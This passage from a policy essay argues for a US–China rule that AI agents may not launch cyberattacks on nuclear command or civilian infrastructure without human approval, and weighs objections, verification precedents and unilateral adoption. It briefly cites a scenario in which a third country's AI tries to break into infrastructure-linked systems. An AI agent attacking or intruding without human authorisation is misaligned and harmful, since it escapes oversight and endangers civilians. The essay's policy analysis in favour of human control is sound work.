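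Beijing mainly worries that safety talks will become another way to hold back its technology. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". When American technology leaders called for slower AI development in 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Xiao Qian describes the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she nevertheless supports practical cooperation alongside competition.

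Washington has similar fears about its lead. At Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Several American agencies also share responsibility for the subject, whereas in China the foreign ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. This makes a negotiating partner easier to find in Beijing, though Chinese diplomats do not command the armed forces.

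A rule about human decisions avoids some of these fears because it doesn't limit how capable either country's AI may become. But the time to agree on one may be short. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, that new American chip restrictions have annoyed Beijing, and that Trump's party has lost both chambers of Congress. According to the Chinese account, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" on strategic stability, which would be an obvious place for such a rule.

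A binding treaty seems out of reach. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House considers a return to that kind of arms control unlikely, but thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might be easier to reach than agreements on nuclear weapons or AI alone. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more pessimistic, saying that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow.

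### Objections to an agreement

Some Americans object that any agreement would bind only the side that complied. Journalists, courts and Congress can expose a broken American promise, while China could break one quietly. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) takes this worry seriously because of Beijing's record after 2015. It responds that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. That response is weaker for cyberattacks, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts them and the rules that do apply are secret.

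A better reply is that the side that kept the rule would lose little. If China secretly let its agents attack without human approval, American commanders could still order any attack the law allowed. They would lose only the time needed to approve it, and requiring approval protects the United States from its own agents' mistakes. The objection is stronger in a long war, when a rival with fully autonomous agents might act faster and more often. A government could apply the rule to nuclear command systems at all times and to conventional infrastructure only in peacetime and crises.

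The rule also leaves out criminals and other states, so it would do nothing to stop a North Korean agent from cutting off an American hospital. But it could still help Washington and Beijing deal with the consequences, because each would have one less reason to suspect the other's machines. In a scenario published in Lawfare, China discovers that an AI from a third country's laboratory is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure, and calls Washington while there is still time to stop it. The two governments could make such a call more easily if they already had an incident channel.

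Private hackers who work for a government create a more serious gap, because a state could technically keep its promise while its contractors released the agents. The rule should therefore cover contractors such as China's i-Soon and the American companies that Trump has authorised to attack criminal networks.

A harder objection to answer is that the rule would seem to permit attacks ordered by humans. If two great powers promise that only people will decide to black out each other's cities, other countries may conclude that such attacks are acceptable as long as a person orders them. The two powers could reduce this risk by adding a sentence stating that the rule authorises no attacks and that existing law and the UN norm on infrastructure still apply. The law of war has the same difficulty, since it regulates fighting without approving of it. Few people took the Lima statement as permission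 for Biden or Xi to use nuclear weapons.

That reply is less satisfactory for nuclear command systems, because a total ban on attacking them would be a better rule. If experts on both sides think that nobody should attack these systems, a promise that only humans will decide to do so might reduce the pressure for a ban. The two governments could state that the human rule is a minimum and that they will keep discussing a ban. They might never agree on one, but they have not done so without the human rule either.

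### Promises that nobody can check

Unverified promises have a mixed record. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days with similar steps. Thousands of weapons left service with no formal verification, although the United States later accused Russia of not completing its promised cuts.

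The difference seems to lie largely in what each government wanted. Soviet leaders thought secret biological weapons would be useful, whereas in 1991 both presidents had reasons to get rid of weapons they feared losing control of. In peacetime, a rule against unauthorised cyberattacks resembles the 1991 case, because a government has every reason to keep its agents under control. In a war, it could come to resemble the biological weapons case, because commanders may see autonomy as an advantage.

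MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement as two independent commitments. In their view, each president favored human control over nuclear weapons for his own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. They want the new AI dialogue to work similarly, with each side sharing what it does about a risk instead of trading concessions. They think red lines could come later, after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations in the dialogue itself, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider too ambitious for now.

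An unverified pledge could still change behaviour inside each government. Once a president has made it publicly, lawyers can cite it, commanders have to write procedures for it, and engineers have grounds to object if they are told to build an agent that can attack without a human decision. These effects would probably be stronger in the United States, but the Chinese Communist Party also punishes officers who act without authority. If an agent attacked a power grid and nobody could say who had approved it, foreign governments could cite the pledge.

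Either country could adopt such a rule without waiting for the other. The United States promised human control over its nuclear decisions in 2022, two years before China made a similar commitment. A president could likewise order that no American AI agent may attack a nuclear command system or cut off a civilian population's electricity unless a named official has approved both the target and the effect. The order would reduce the risk of an accidental American attack even if China did not believe it. If the president also published the order, Chinese officials could compare it with their own rules.
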